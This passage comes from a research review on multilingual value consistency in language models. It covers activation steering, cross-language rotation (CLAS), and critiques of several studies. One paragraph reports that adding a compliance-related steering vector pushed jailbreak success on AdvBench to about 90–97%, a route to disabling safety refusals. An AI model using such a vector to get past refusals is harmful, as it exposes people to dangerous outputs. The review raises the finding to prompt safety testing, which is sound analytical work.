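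Finally, consistency on multiple-choice questions would have to carry over to ordinary replies. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small scale in English and Chinese, letting two models reason before answering maths and knowledge questions. The overlap between the questions each model answered correctly in the two languages rose by 0.9 to 3.4 points, and accuracy rose too. But each question still had a correct final answer, so the test doesn't show whether open-ended advice would become more consistent.

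A developer could reduce the risk of erasing real differences by naming a country in every training question. DCO would then push the model to give the same answer about Egyptians in English and in Arabic, without pushing its answers about Egyptians towards its answers about Americans. The weights could favour whichever language already fits Egyptian survey data better, which may well be English. The aim would be answers that depend on the country and not on the language, but no published study appears to have tried this.

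## Steering activations towards a chosen set of values

Activation steering changes a model's internal states, not its weights, so a developer can turn it off or change its strength for each request. The developer also only has to store a small vector for each set of values instead of a retrained model. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so people who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use it.

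Most researchers steer towards a target, such as a list of values or a country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Steering towards the same target in every language might also reduce drift between languages, because answers that all move towards one point should end up closer together. In published results, drift fell for some models but not for others.

### How to make and apply a steering vector

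A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Steering is based on the assumption that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so that adding the right list of numbers to a hidden state makes the concept more prominent in the output.

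Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, use a version with six steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples. Each pair describes one situation and two choices, one that upholds the value and one that goes against it.
2. Run the examples through the model and average the hidden states at each layer. Call the averages μ⁺ for the choices that uphold the value and μ⁻ for the others. Averaging over many situations cancels the topics and wordings that both sides share.
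3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is the steering vector: v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖.
4. Choose the layers where the two averages are furthest apart, as measured by D = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖. Xu and colleagues keep the top half.
5. While the model generates text, replace the hidden state h at those layers with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
6. Add a gate that leaves unrelated prompts alone. The model is steered only if the cosine similarity between h and v, which is (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖), exceeds a threshold τ.

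Suppose hidden states had only three numbers. If μ⁺ is (3, 2, 1) and μ⁻ is (1, 1, −1), the difference is (2, 1, 2). Its length is 3, so v is (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). A new prompt produces the state (1, 0, 2), whose similarity to v is 0.89. Xu and colleagues set α = 1 and τ = 0.1, so the gate opens and the state becomes (1.67, 0.33, 2.67). Another prompt produces (−2, 1, 1), whose similarity is −0.14, so the gate stays closed.

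A low similarity can mean that a prompt has nothing to do with the value, or that the model is likely to respond in a way that conflicts with it. In the second case, the gate stays closed when a developer would most want to steer. The gate could also create drift between languages. If prompts in Arabic produce states less similar to v than prompts in Chinese do, the gate will open less often in Arabic. A developer should therefore count how often it opens in each language.

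The strength, α, needs tuning for each model. When Xu and colleagues raised α from 0 to 5 for Qwen3-8B in Chinese, its score fell sharply once α passed 1. Values of α from different studies aren't comparable, because some researchers skip the scaling in step 3.

### Twelve Chinese values in six languages

Xu and colleagues steered towards what they call Chinese Social Values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. These are the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. The topics for the dilemmas came from *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The target is therefore a state-linked list, so a high score doesn't show that a model answers as people in China do.

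DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote 19,200 dilemmas in Chinese, and the researchers kept the 14,400 that two annotators both approved. Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, which graduate students checked, brought the total to 86,400. Each language had 12,000 dilemmas available for making vectors and 2,400 for testing them.

The study measures a Likert score and a support rate. For the Likert score, the model is given a dilemma and only the choice that upholds the value, and rates from 0 to 4 how much that choice resembles its own. The results appear to be rescaled to a maximum of 100. The support rate is the probability that the model picks the upholding choice over the alternative.

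In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county has to decide whether to build tourist resorts that could damage wildlife habitats. The choice labelled "freedom" is to build them, because local governments should be free to choose their own path. Mistral-7B rated this choice 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian, which covers the full range of the scale. However, the model's explanation in Chinese was about protecting nature, so the low rating is weak evidence of its attitude to freedom.

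Many of the alternatives are also easy to reject. The researchers set equality against "racial superiority", dedication against "laziness in governance" and friendliness against "revenge culture". This may be why most models scored near the maximum before steering, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

### Whether steering towards one target reduced drift

The table shows Likert scores before and after steering in the four languages for which Xu and colleagues compare methods. Each score is the average of the scores for the twelve values, and the range is the highest score minus the lowest.

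| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.55 → 83.40 | 88.06 → 91.56 | 79.55 → 89.76 | 91.36 → 93.18 | 27.81 → 9.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.02 → 94.58 | 93.69 → 96.90 | 90.18 → 96.13 | 89.56 → 96.22 | 4.67 → 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.03 → 91.47 | 88.97 → 90.79 | 91.78 → 92.12 | 87.34 → 87.78 | 4.44 → 4.34 |
| LLaMA-8B | 87.53 → 92.00 | 88.52 → 92.58 | 87.02 → 92.51 | 81.69 → 99.81 | 6.83 → 7.81 |

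All sixteen scores rose, but the range across languages fell substantially for only two of the four models. Russian was LLaMA-8B's lowest-scoring language before steering and its highest by far afterwards, so the model's drift reversed direction and grew slightly. The table may understate LLaMA-8B's drift because it leaves out Arabic, where the model's support for these values was notably weak.

The results for Mistral-7B are the best evidence that steering can reduce drift. Steering closed 54% of the gap between the model's score and 100 in Chinese and 50% in Japanese, the languages where the model had scored lowest. It closed only 29% of the gap in English and 21% in Russian, where the model already scored well.

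Qwen3-8B's smaller range may have more to do with the end of the scale. Suppose steering closes a fraction f of the distance to 100 in every language. A score s then becomes:

s + f(100 − s) = (1 − f)s + 100f

The term 100f is the same for every language, so the range shrinks to (1 − f) times its old size. For Qwen3-8B, steering closed between 51% and 64% of the distance to 100 in each language, and the range fell by half. Any method that pushed all the scores towards 100 would have had a similar effect.

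The support rates are a good check on this, because they started at around 62% and had plenty of room to rise. Xu and colleagues list them by value for Qwen3-8B. (The caption calls these figures Likert scores, but their averages match the support rates in the text.) The range across the four languages grew for all twelve values, and its average rose from 1.6 points to 5.6. Rule of law changed most:

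| Support rate for rule of law | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 66.88 | 64.60 | 64.35 | 63.22 | 3.66 |
| After steering | 82.50 | 73.08 | 93.50 | 84.88 | 20.42 |

When Qwen3-8B had to choose between two actions, it showed very little drift before steering, and steering created some. The vector moved the model in the right direction in nearly every case, but had a much stronger effect in some languages than in others. Judged by the Likert scores alone, steering would have appeared to halve the drift.

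Vectors made from Chinese examples also raised the Likert score in the five other languages Xu and colleagues tried. This suggests that the model's internal representations of these values partly overlap across languages, but it doesn't show that steering makes the model express them to the same degree in each language.

### Other methods, other tests and the cost to the model

Xu and colleagues compared their method with three others that change a model's internal states:

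- A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many simpler features, finds the features to strengthen.
- LAPE looks for individual neurons that respond to a particular value.
- A causal method selects layers using the hidden state at the last word fragment of each choice.

Across the four models and four languages, the new method raised the Likert score by an average of 5.87 points, compared with 4.40 for the causal method and 3.50 for LAPE. The sparse autoencoder was available for only two models. Its gain for LLaMA-8B in Russian implies a score of 106, which must be an error if the scale ends at 100.

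The new method did little harm to Qwen3-8B's general knowledge. On three parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, its scores changed by −0.28 points for science and mathematics, −0.49 for the humanities and +0.04 for other subjects. The sparse autoencoder lowered each score by 5 to 7 points. LAPE and the causal method each lowered the science and mathematics score by about 5 points and the other two by less than 1.5. The gate probably helps, since few exam questions should resemble a dilemma about patriotism.

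The choice of layers also matters. In a separate test, where the unsteered Qwen3-8B already scored 97.38, steering the chosen half of the layers added 1.62 points, while steering a random selection of the same size added 0.48. Steering every layer lowered the score by 4.99 points and made the text repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.90 to 0.50.

The vectors had some effect outside the dilemmas. On 371 questions from FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark with open-ended answers, an automatic scorer rated the steered replies as less harmful in all four categories. On ValuePrism, an English dataset, accuracy improved for five of seven values and fell slightly for democracy. Each benchmark is in a single language, so neither can measure how steering affected drift.

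### Steering along the axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) chose a target based on survey data. They turned the ten survey items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into 600 everyday dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, the question about the importance of religion became a dilemma about a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The model picks option A or B, and its probabilities for the two letters determine its position on the map.

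To check the dilemmas, the researchers gave some of them to 65 people in Vietnam, along with the original survey questions. Answers to the dilemmas and the survey questions were significantly correlated for six of the ten items. For one of the six, trust, the correlation was negative (−0.30), so the trust dilemmas may not measure what the survey question does.

Dang and colleagues used half of the dilemmas to make one vector for each axis and the other half to test it. They used three small models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B) and four target countries (Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam). The vectors contain no information about any country, so the researchers targeted each one by adjusting α until the model's position on the map was as close as possible to that country's. They also combined steering with a prompt that uses the country's average survey answers to describe a person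 from there. The table gives the distance to the target, averaged over the four countries.

| Model | Default | Country named in prompt | Survey profile in prompt | Survey profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Qwen's apparently excellent result comes from a lenient test. The prompt gives the model the country's answers to the same ten questions that define the map, and the researchers tuned the steering strength using the distance measure they later reported, though on different dilemmas. The result shows that a model can be moved to a known position, but not that steering would improve the fit on questions for which the developer has no survey data.

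The tuning also didn't always carry over to new dilemmas. For Gemma, adding the vector to the survey profile increased the distance to Denmark from 1.19 to 1.63 and to Vietnam from 1.18 to 1.67, even though the search could have set the vector's strength to zero.

The profiles seem to contain a mistake. The Mexican one describes a man who is "not at all happy", supposedly because that option is closest to the national average. On a four-point scale, the average can only be closest to the last option if at least half the population chose it. That is very unlikely in Mexico, so the scale was probably reversed.

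Every dilemma was in English, so the study has no results on drift. It also measured task quality on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test. Steering alone lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 4.4 for Gemma. The largest loss was 7.8 points, when Gemma was given a survey profile and steered with a vector made under that profile. The profile alone lowered Gemma's accuracy by 4.6 points, and steering lowered it by another 3.2. These losses are larger than those Xu and colleagues found using a gate, but the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

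### Why one value is hard to change on its own

Dang and colleagues found that steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. They call this latent entanglement and measure it with a ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that steering moves a model along one axis without moving it along the other. The ratio averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so a one-unit push towards self-expression values also moved the models roughly three quarters of a unit on the traditional-secular axis. Adding a survey profile to the prompt lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but only to about 0.74 for the other two.

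This matters most for countries that combine values in a way the model doesn't. Suppose each vector moves the model by 1 on its own axis and 0.8 on the other, and that the effects add up. To move by 1 on both axes, the developer needs strengths of only 0.56 and 0.56. To move by 1 on the first axis and stay put on the second, the strengths a and b have to satisfy:

a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.8a + b = 0

The solution is a = 2.78 and b = −2.22. The two vectors mostly cancel out, so the developer needs about five times as much total steering for a smaller movement. Dang and colleagues found that the effect of a vector levels off at a strength of 0.5 to 0.6, so steering that strongly may not be possible. Countries where people are traditional but value self-expression, as in much of Latin America, would be hard to reach with vectors alone.

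The two axes are also correlated among real countries (r = 0.474), and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models have learned this pattern. If so, they seem to exaggerate it. With both axes on a standard scale, a country one unit higher on one axis would be, on average, 0.47 units higher on the other, well below the models' 0.72 to 0.81. This comparison is rough because the map's axes are not quite on a standard scale.

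Averages can hide further side effects. A vector for the survival and self-expression axis moved Qwen 0.15 units towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 towards survival in legal ones, but the overall shift was almost exactly zero.

### Values from a prompt and values from training

A developer can make the contrasting examples by telling the model to prioritise a value and recording its hidden states, or by giving no such instruction and looking for replies that happen to express the value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the resulting vectors, which they call prompted and intrinsic respectively, in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*.

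One study used the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, power and tradition, and 26,334 real questions from chatbot users. GPT-4o-mini labelled which replies expressed each value. The vector for each value is the difference between the average hidden states of replies that expressed the value and those that didn't. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B.

The two vectors for a value point in partly the same direction. To find out what each contributes by itself, Han and colleagues removed the part of one vector that lies along the other. For an intrinsic vector v and a prompted vector p, the remainder is:

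v − [(v · p) / (p · p)] p

On Schwartz's own questionnaire, which has a six-point scale, intrinsic vectors raised the score for the target value by an average of 1.74 points and prompted vectors by 2.21. After the subtraction, the intrinsic remainder raised it by 0.47 points and the prompted remainder by 1.62. Prompted vectors therefore contain a component that raises the score and that intrinsic vectors lack.

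Much of the difference between a value's prompted vector and its intrinsic vector seems to be a general tendency to obey instructions. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values, the differences pointed in similar directions. They then added the average difference to models that had received harmful requests along with a system prompt urging them to comply. On AdvBench, a set of such requests, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who makes vectors from prompts may therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident, and should repeat the safety tests with steering switched on.

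Intrinsic vectors also produced more varied text than prompted ones. Replies steered towards achievement often used words like "work" and "project" with an intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with a prompted one. The prompted vector's wording resembles the caricatures that cultural prompting can produce, which suggests that a vector made from a prompt keeps some of the prompt's exaggeration.

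All the vectors came from English text, but Han and colleagues also tested them in four other languages. The next table shows the change in score for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values. In the free-form test, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10.

| Vector and test | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
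| Intrinsic, questionnaire | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 | 0.84 |
| Prompted, questionnaire | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 | 1.22 |
| Intrinsic, free-form | +1.03 | +0.85 | +1.01 | +1.06 | +0.93 | 0.21 |
| Prompted, free-form | +1.12 | +0.80 | +1.23 | +1.27 | +0.78 | 0.49 |

The vectors worked in every language, but their effect was larger in some than in others. If the model had started with the same questionnaire score in Chinese and Spanish, the prompted vectors would have left the two scores 1.22 points apart. The table gives changes in score and not final scores, so it doesn't show whether the differences between languages grew or shrank. Intrinsic vectors had a more even effect across languages in both tests, so they are the better choice for someone who wants consistency.

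These results are little evidence of how much steering inherently reduces a model's performance, because Han and colleagues deliberately chose the greatest strength that lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 5 points. A loss close to 5 points was therefore part of the design.

### Steering towards local answers

Steering can also make a model answer as if it knew where the user lived. Veselovsky and colleagues tried this with Gemma2-9b to narrow the gap they had found between prompts that name a country and prompts that only use its language. To make a vector for Turkey, they took the hidden states for questions that began "I live in Turkey" and subtracted those for the same questions without that sentence. The questions concerned names, cities and cultural facts, so the results may not apply to moral or political views. The table shows the share of answers that suited the country.

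| Country | Language only | Steered | Steered with other countries' vectors | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 68% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 69% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 68% | 91% |

Steering closed between a quarter and two thirds of the gap. Naming the country in the prompt worked better for all four, but it also made the model's stories more alike and more stereotyped. Steered stories were almost as varied as those written with no mention of a country. A model acting as judge found them more faithful to the culture, but no one from the countries rated them.

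The fourth column of the table comes from what Veselovsky and colleagues call a universal vector, the average of the vectors for all the other cultures. It moves answers towards whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. For values, this would increase drift, because it strengthens the link between language and answer. A vector for one named country is more useful to a developer who wants answers to depend on the country and not on the language. Their vectors made from English prompts also worked in other languages, so a user's country setting could select the vector, whatever language the user writes in.

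The best layers for applying such a vector depend on the model, but later layers look promising. In Gemma2-9b, steering began to work at around layer 19 and continued to help until layer 28. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) reports that steering towards local culture works best in deeper layers. In those layers, the local vector is nearly perpendicular to one that steers towards English, so adding one should barely affect the other.

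Developers can also learn a vector from preference pairs instead of computing it from averages. *YaPO* (2026) does this with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and tests the vectors in five languages and fifteen cultural contexts. They did better than those from an earlier learned method, particularly when the prompt didn't name the culture. The tests covered only two Gemma-2 models.

### How steering compares with prompting on human data

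Most of these studies compare steering with weaker versions of itself or with a simple prompt. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) makes a tougher comparison. It tests the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, written in the languages of 20 countries. Millions of people had already answered such dilemmas in an online experiment, and their answers provide a measure of each country's preferences on six attributes, such as age and the number of lives saved. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's preferences and the country's.

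| Method | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's survey answers | 0.452 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Prompt with several personas, answers combined | 0.364 |
| Dao-Sy and colleagues' method | 0.346 |

Steering reduced misalignment by about 5%, while combining the answers of several personas reduced it by 20% without access to the model's internal states. Dao-Sy and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have tuned the steering as carefully as a specialist would. Still, their result is a reason not to judge a steering vector by how far it moves a model. The Chinese values study produced large shifts towards a target defined by its own dilemmas. Dao-Sy and colleagues used a target that came from people, and the same kind of intervention barely moved the model closer to it.

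## Steering activations towards the same position in every language

In the Chinese values study, steering towards one list of values had uneven effects across languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering (CLAS), which is meant to make the effects more even and was developed to reduce political bias in many languages at once. CLAS rotates the model's internal states for each language to align with those for English, computes one shared steering direction, and steers more strongly when the model is confident.

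In their test, the model's average positions in 32 languages moved much closer together, mostly because every language's score shrank towards zero by about the same proportion. This convergence is therefore weak evidence that the model now takes the same position in each language.

### Why a vector from one language may misfire in another

A steering vector made from texts in one language works in another only if the model represents the concept in a similar direction in both. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, and the direction from left-wing to right-wing were (1, 0) in English and (0.6, 0.8) in Urdu, giving a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding the English vector to an Urdu state would move it 0.6 units along the Urdu direction and 0.8 units at right angles to it, and the sideways movement might change something unrelated. If the similarity were negative, the vector would shift the model's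 politics in the opposite direction to the one intended.

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) made separate vectors in each language for concepts such as fairness and harmfulness. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, which was trained mostly on English text, the English vectors were relatively unlike those of other languages. Transfer also tended to work in only one direction between languages with a lot of training text and those with little.

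Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, studied the problem in political opinions. They made liberal and conservative vectors for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 1,280 English texts of each kind. They applied the vectors to the 256 attention heads (components that pass information between words) that best separated the two kinds of text. The model then answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass in five languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt.

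The English vectors also shifted the model's political position in the other four languages, but they sometimes made many of its answers unusable. The table gives the average number of unusable answers out of 62, at the middle of the three reported strengths.

| Language | Before steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
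| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

Steering towards liberal answers left only 29 of 62 answers usable in Turkish, but almost all of them usable in English. A developer who tuned the steering strength in English would therefore have missed the problem. Steering towards conservative answers was harmless in Turkish but harmful in Romanian. A political position based on 29 Turkish answers isn't comparable with one based on all 62.

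Other concepts seem to transfer much better. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares each language's vector for positive or negative sentiment with a multilingual one. The cosine similarity was at least 0.98 in Gemma-3, and the lowest in the other two models was 0.94, for Javanese in Qwen-3. At 0.94, a vector keeps 94% of its intended effect.

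*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for figures of speech. The average of other languages' vectors did at least as well as a language's own vector in 15 of 24 comparisons. A plain average may therefore be enough for some concepts, and the rotation in CLAS has to be shown to improve on it. Nadeem and colleagues compare CLAS with separate vectors for each language, but that comparison doesn't show whether any advantage comes from the rotation or the averaging.

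### Rotating one language onto another

The rotation comes from earlier work on translating words. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (Smith, Turban and colleagues, 2017) compares the problem to two cartographers who each map England without a compass. Both maps are correct, but one is turned relative to the other. If the maps have the same shape, rotating one until the major cities line up also lines up every other place.

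For CLAS, the cities are political statements. Let H_l be a matrix with one row per statement, where each row is the model's hidden state for that statement in language l. Let H_en be the same matrix for English. The task is to find:

R = the orthogonal matrix that minimises ‖H_l R − H_en‖²

Orthogonal means that RᵀR = I, so R can rotate or reflect the states but can't stretch them. Because the lengths stay fixed, minimising the distance is the same as maximising the overlap between the rotated states and the English ones. *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation* (2018) derives the solution in a few lines. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into two orthogonal matrices, U and V, and a diagonal one, Σ:

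H_lᵀ H_en = U Σ Vᵀ, which gives R = U Vᵀ

Suppose two statements produce the states (2, 0) and (0, 1) in English, and (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) in Urdu. Then H_lᵀ H_en has the rows (2.4, −0.8) and (3.2, 0.6), and R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the Urdu states by R rotates them by 53 degrees and maps them exactly onto the English states.

Real hidden states won't line up this neatly. A rotation can't help if the model represents a concept more weakly in Urdu, or if two statements that are close together in English are far apart in Urdu. Data are also scarce, since Smith and colleagues had 5,000 word pairs and the Political Compass has only 62 statements. Hidden states in the models that Nadeem and colleagues steered have 4,096 numbers. If each statement supplies one row, the data determine the rotation in at most 62 dimensions and leave the rest arbitrary. The fitted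 rotation could line up the 62 statements well and still fail on a new political question.

### The shared direction and its sign

After the rotation, CLAS averages the difference between neutral and biased states over L languages, and uses the result to change the hidden state h while the model writes. The equations appear in the paper as:

(1) v = (1/L) Σ (h_neutral − h_biased)

(4) h′ = h − γv

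These signs appear inconsistent. The vector v points from biased to neutral, so subtracting it moves the state away from neutral. If the biased state is 3 and the neutral state is 0, then v = −3. With a strength γ of 0.5, equation (4) gives 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, while adding the vector would give 1.5. The reported scores moved towards neutral, so the code probably has the right sign and only the paper is wrong. Anyone rebuilding the method needs to reverse the sign in one of the two equations.

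Equation (4) also leaves out a step. The shared direction v is in English coordinates, so to steer an unrotated Urdu state, the developer has to rotate v into Urdu coordinates by using vRᵀ instead.

### Steering harder when the model is confident

CLAS sets the strength separately at each step of writing. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_K to K possible outputs, its uncertainty u and the steering strength γ are:

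u = −(1 / log K) × Σ p log p

γ = γ_max × (1 − u)

The uncertainty u is 0 when one output has all the probability and 1 when all K outputs are equally likely. With four options at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, u is 0.12, so CLAS steers at 88% of full strength. If two of the four options have 50% each, u is 0.5 and the strength falls to half. This scaling is meant to correct confident, one-sided answers and leave uncertain ones mostly unchanged.

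How much this matters depends on K. A model that writes sentences chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If K is the vocabulary size, say 32,000, an even split of probability between two fragments gives an uncertainty of only 0.07, so CLAS steers at close to full strength nearly all the time.

Confidence about the next word is also a poor measure of political conviction. A model can assign a high probability to "the" as the next word in a sentence that presents both sides. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may not reflect ideological certainty on nuanced questions. The model may also receive less correction in Zulu than in English if it predicts Zulu words with less confidence.

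### What happened to the scores in 32 languages

Nadeem and colleagues tested steering on Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, two small models. They published average scores for 62 Political Compass statements in each of 32 languages, before and after CLAS. A classifier judged how likely each reply was to mean "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree". The score was the classifier's confidence in the top label, multiplied by 10 for a strong answer or 5 for a moderate one, with a plus or minus sign for its direction. Negative averages are supposed to indicate left-wing or libertarian leanings, and positive ones right-wing or authoritarian leanings. Here are eight of the 32 languages:

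| Language | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.492 | −0.781 | 0.31 |
| Persian | −2.171 | −0.684 | 0.32 |
| English | −1.098 | −0.366 | 0.33 |
| Afrikaans | −1.040 | −0.412 | 0.40 |
| Hindi | −0.160 | −0.071 | 0.44 |
| Amharic | 1.181 | 0.438 | 0.37 |
| Xhosa | 2.021 | 0.731 | 0.36 |
| Zulu | 2.621 | 0.904 | 0.34 |

Steering shrank every language's score to between 0.31 and 0.44 times its old value, which reduced the range across all 32 languages from 5.11 to 1.69. The smaller range may overstate the gain in consistency, because the order of the languages barely changed. Only three of the 496 pairs swapped places, and no score changed sign. Portuguese remained the most left-wing language and Zulu the most right-wing.

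Multiplying every original score by 0.339 reproduces the steered scores with a typical error of about 0.02. This match is surprisingly close, given that the 95% confidence intervals after steering extend about 0.5 on either side of each score. Nadeem and colleagues say steering preserves leanings that are "culturally grounded". But shrinking every score by the same proportion would preserve all the leanings, including any that came from a bad translation.

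Some of the shrinkage may have come from the replies becoming vaguer. Under the scoring rule, the size of a score is always at least five times the classifier's confidence. The width of the published intervals implies that the typical size of an English statement's score was about 4.2 before steering and 2.2 afterwards. After steering, the classifier's average confidence in its top label was therefore at most about 45% in English, and below 50% in every language. Guessing among four labels would give 25%. These limits assume that every reply received one of the four labels and that the intervals come from resampling the 62 statements. If so, the classifier was often unsure how to label the steered model's replies, and the scoring rule moves a reply's score towards neutral when confidence is low.

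### How a test could detect real agreement

Zero is a poor target for testing consistency, because anything that weakens answers also brings them closer together. A nonzero target would make a better test. For example, if a model scores −2.5 in Portuguese and 2.6 in Zulu, a developer could steer towards 2 in both.

| What steering does | Portuguese | Zulu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens every answer, as in the CLAS results | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
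| Adds 2 points in every language | −0.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Moves every language to the target | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Only the last result would show that the model had reached the same position in both languages. When the target is zero, the first and third results differ only in how far the scores have moved.

The developer should also compare individual statements, since opposite shifts can cancel out in an average. A good measure is the share of statements on which the model takes the same side in both languages. If steering doesn't raise that share, it has only reduced the size of the differences between the model's answers in the two languages.

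A random vector of the same length is a useful control. If it shrinks the scores about as much as CLAS does, the effect comes from disturbing the model and has little to do with politics. Finally, the test needs statements that were not used to make the vectors. Nadeem and colleagues made their steering vectors from Political Compass statements and then scored the model on the same questionnaire.

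### English as the reference language

CLAS rotates every language's activations onto the English geometry. This doesn't force the model to give its English answers, because CLAS steers towards neutral and changed the English score too. However, if the model associates gun ownership with the political right in English but not in Thai, CLAS still rotates the Thai states towards the English pattern. Nadeem and colleagues warn that this may leave an English-centred bias, especially in culturally distant languages and those with little training data.

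English may also be the least suitable reference of the five European languages they compared. In their measurements, Mistral's hidden states separated opposing political positions most clearly in German and French, and least clearly in English. A developer could instead rotate every language towards the average of all of them, recompute the average and repeat until it stops changing. This would avoid choosing a reference language, though the result would still depend on which languages were averaged.

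### What the Political Compass can measure

None of these results measure survey fit, because the Political Compass is not a survey of a population. The compass also reduces politics to two axes, with no obvious place for a dispute over caste or the role of a monarchy. Gurgurov and colleagues call it a Western-centred framework that may not capture political views elsewhere, and Nadeem and colleagues make the same point.

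The test's zero point also depends on how the test was designed. In the scoring formula that Gurgurov and colleagues used, 17 statements count towards the economic axis and 45 towards the social axis, and each axis has a fixed offset, 0.38 for the economic and 2.41 for the social. Different statements or offsets would move the centre, so a model steered to zero is neutral only by the standards of whoever wrote the test.

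The CLAS tables simplify further by combining both axes into one number, so a model that is left-wing on the economy and authoritarian on social questions could score close to zero without being neutral on either.

The direction of the score is also unclear. Agreeing that globalisation should primarily serve humanity and not the interests of transnational corporations is the left-wing answer, while agreeing with many of the other statements is the right-wing one. The published scoring rule doesn't mention reversing the sign to account for this. If nobody reversed it, a high score means only that the model tends to agree. That would fit the results before steering, when the highest scores were in Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga, Thai, Northern Sotho and Amharic. Small models are weak in most of these languages, which may make them more likely to agree with a statement whatever its content.

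Translation adds more uncertainty. Nadeem and colleagues call the statements human-translated, but the statements come from Helwe and colleagues' benchmark, which used machine translation. The tables also list "tr" (Turkish) and "tk" (normally the code for Turkmen) separately, yet the instruction printed for "tk" is in Turkish. If both rows are Turkish, the same language received two scores before steering, −1.133 and 0.809, which differ by 1.9 points.

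The answer format also affects the views a model expresses. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Röttger and colleagues (2024) found open-ended answers from Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 to be more libertarian and right-leaning than multiple-choice answers, which were often neutral or refusals. CLAS was at least tested on replies of two or three sentences, which are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice answers.

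The questionnaire can still detect that a model's answers vary by language. Gurgurov and colleagues gave it to seven models in 14 languages, using the official translations, and found significant differences between languages for every model. On the social axis, the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-Expanse differed significantly in 28 of the 91 language pairs, and the 32-billion version in 53. Yet the larger model's positions were closer together in nearly all the languages. The number of significant differences is therefore a bad measure of drift, because steadier answers make even small gaps detectable.

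### What CLAS costs the model

Nadeem and colleagues say that CLAS preserves response quality, but provide little evidence for this. Their automatic quality score depends on a reply's length, coherence and variety of words. A fluent reply could do well on all three while avoiding the question or getting the facts wrong.

Their quality comparison also covers two simpler methods, one that steers a single layer and one that combines vectors from several layers. The second had higher and steadier quality scores, but neither includes the rotation or the adjustable strength that distinguish CLAS. They ran no knowledge or reasoning tests on the steered models, and no human judged the replies, so it is unknown how much CLAS reduces task quality. Gurgurov and colleagues' Turkish results are a good reason to measure any loss separately in each language, starting with a count of unusable answers.

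### Prompts and vectors for consistent facts

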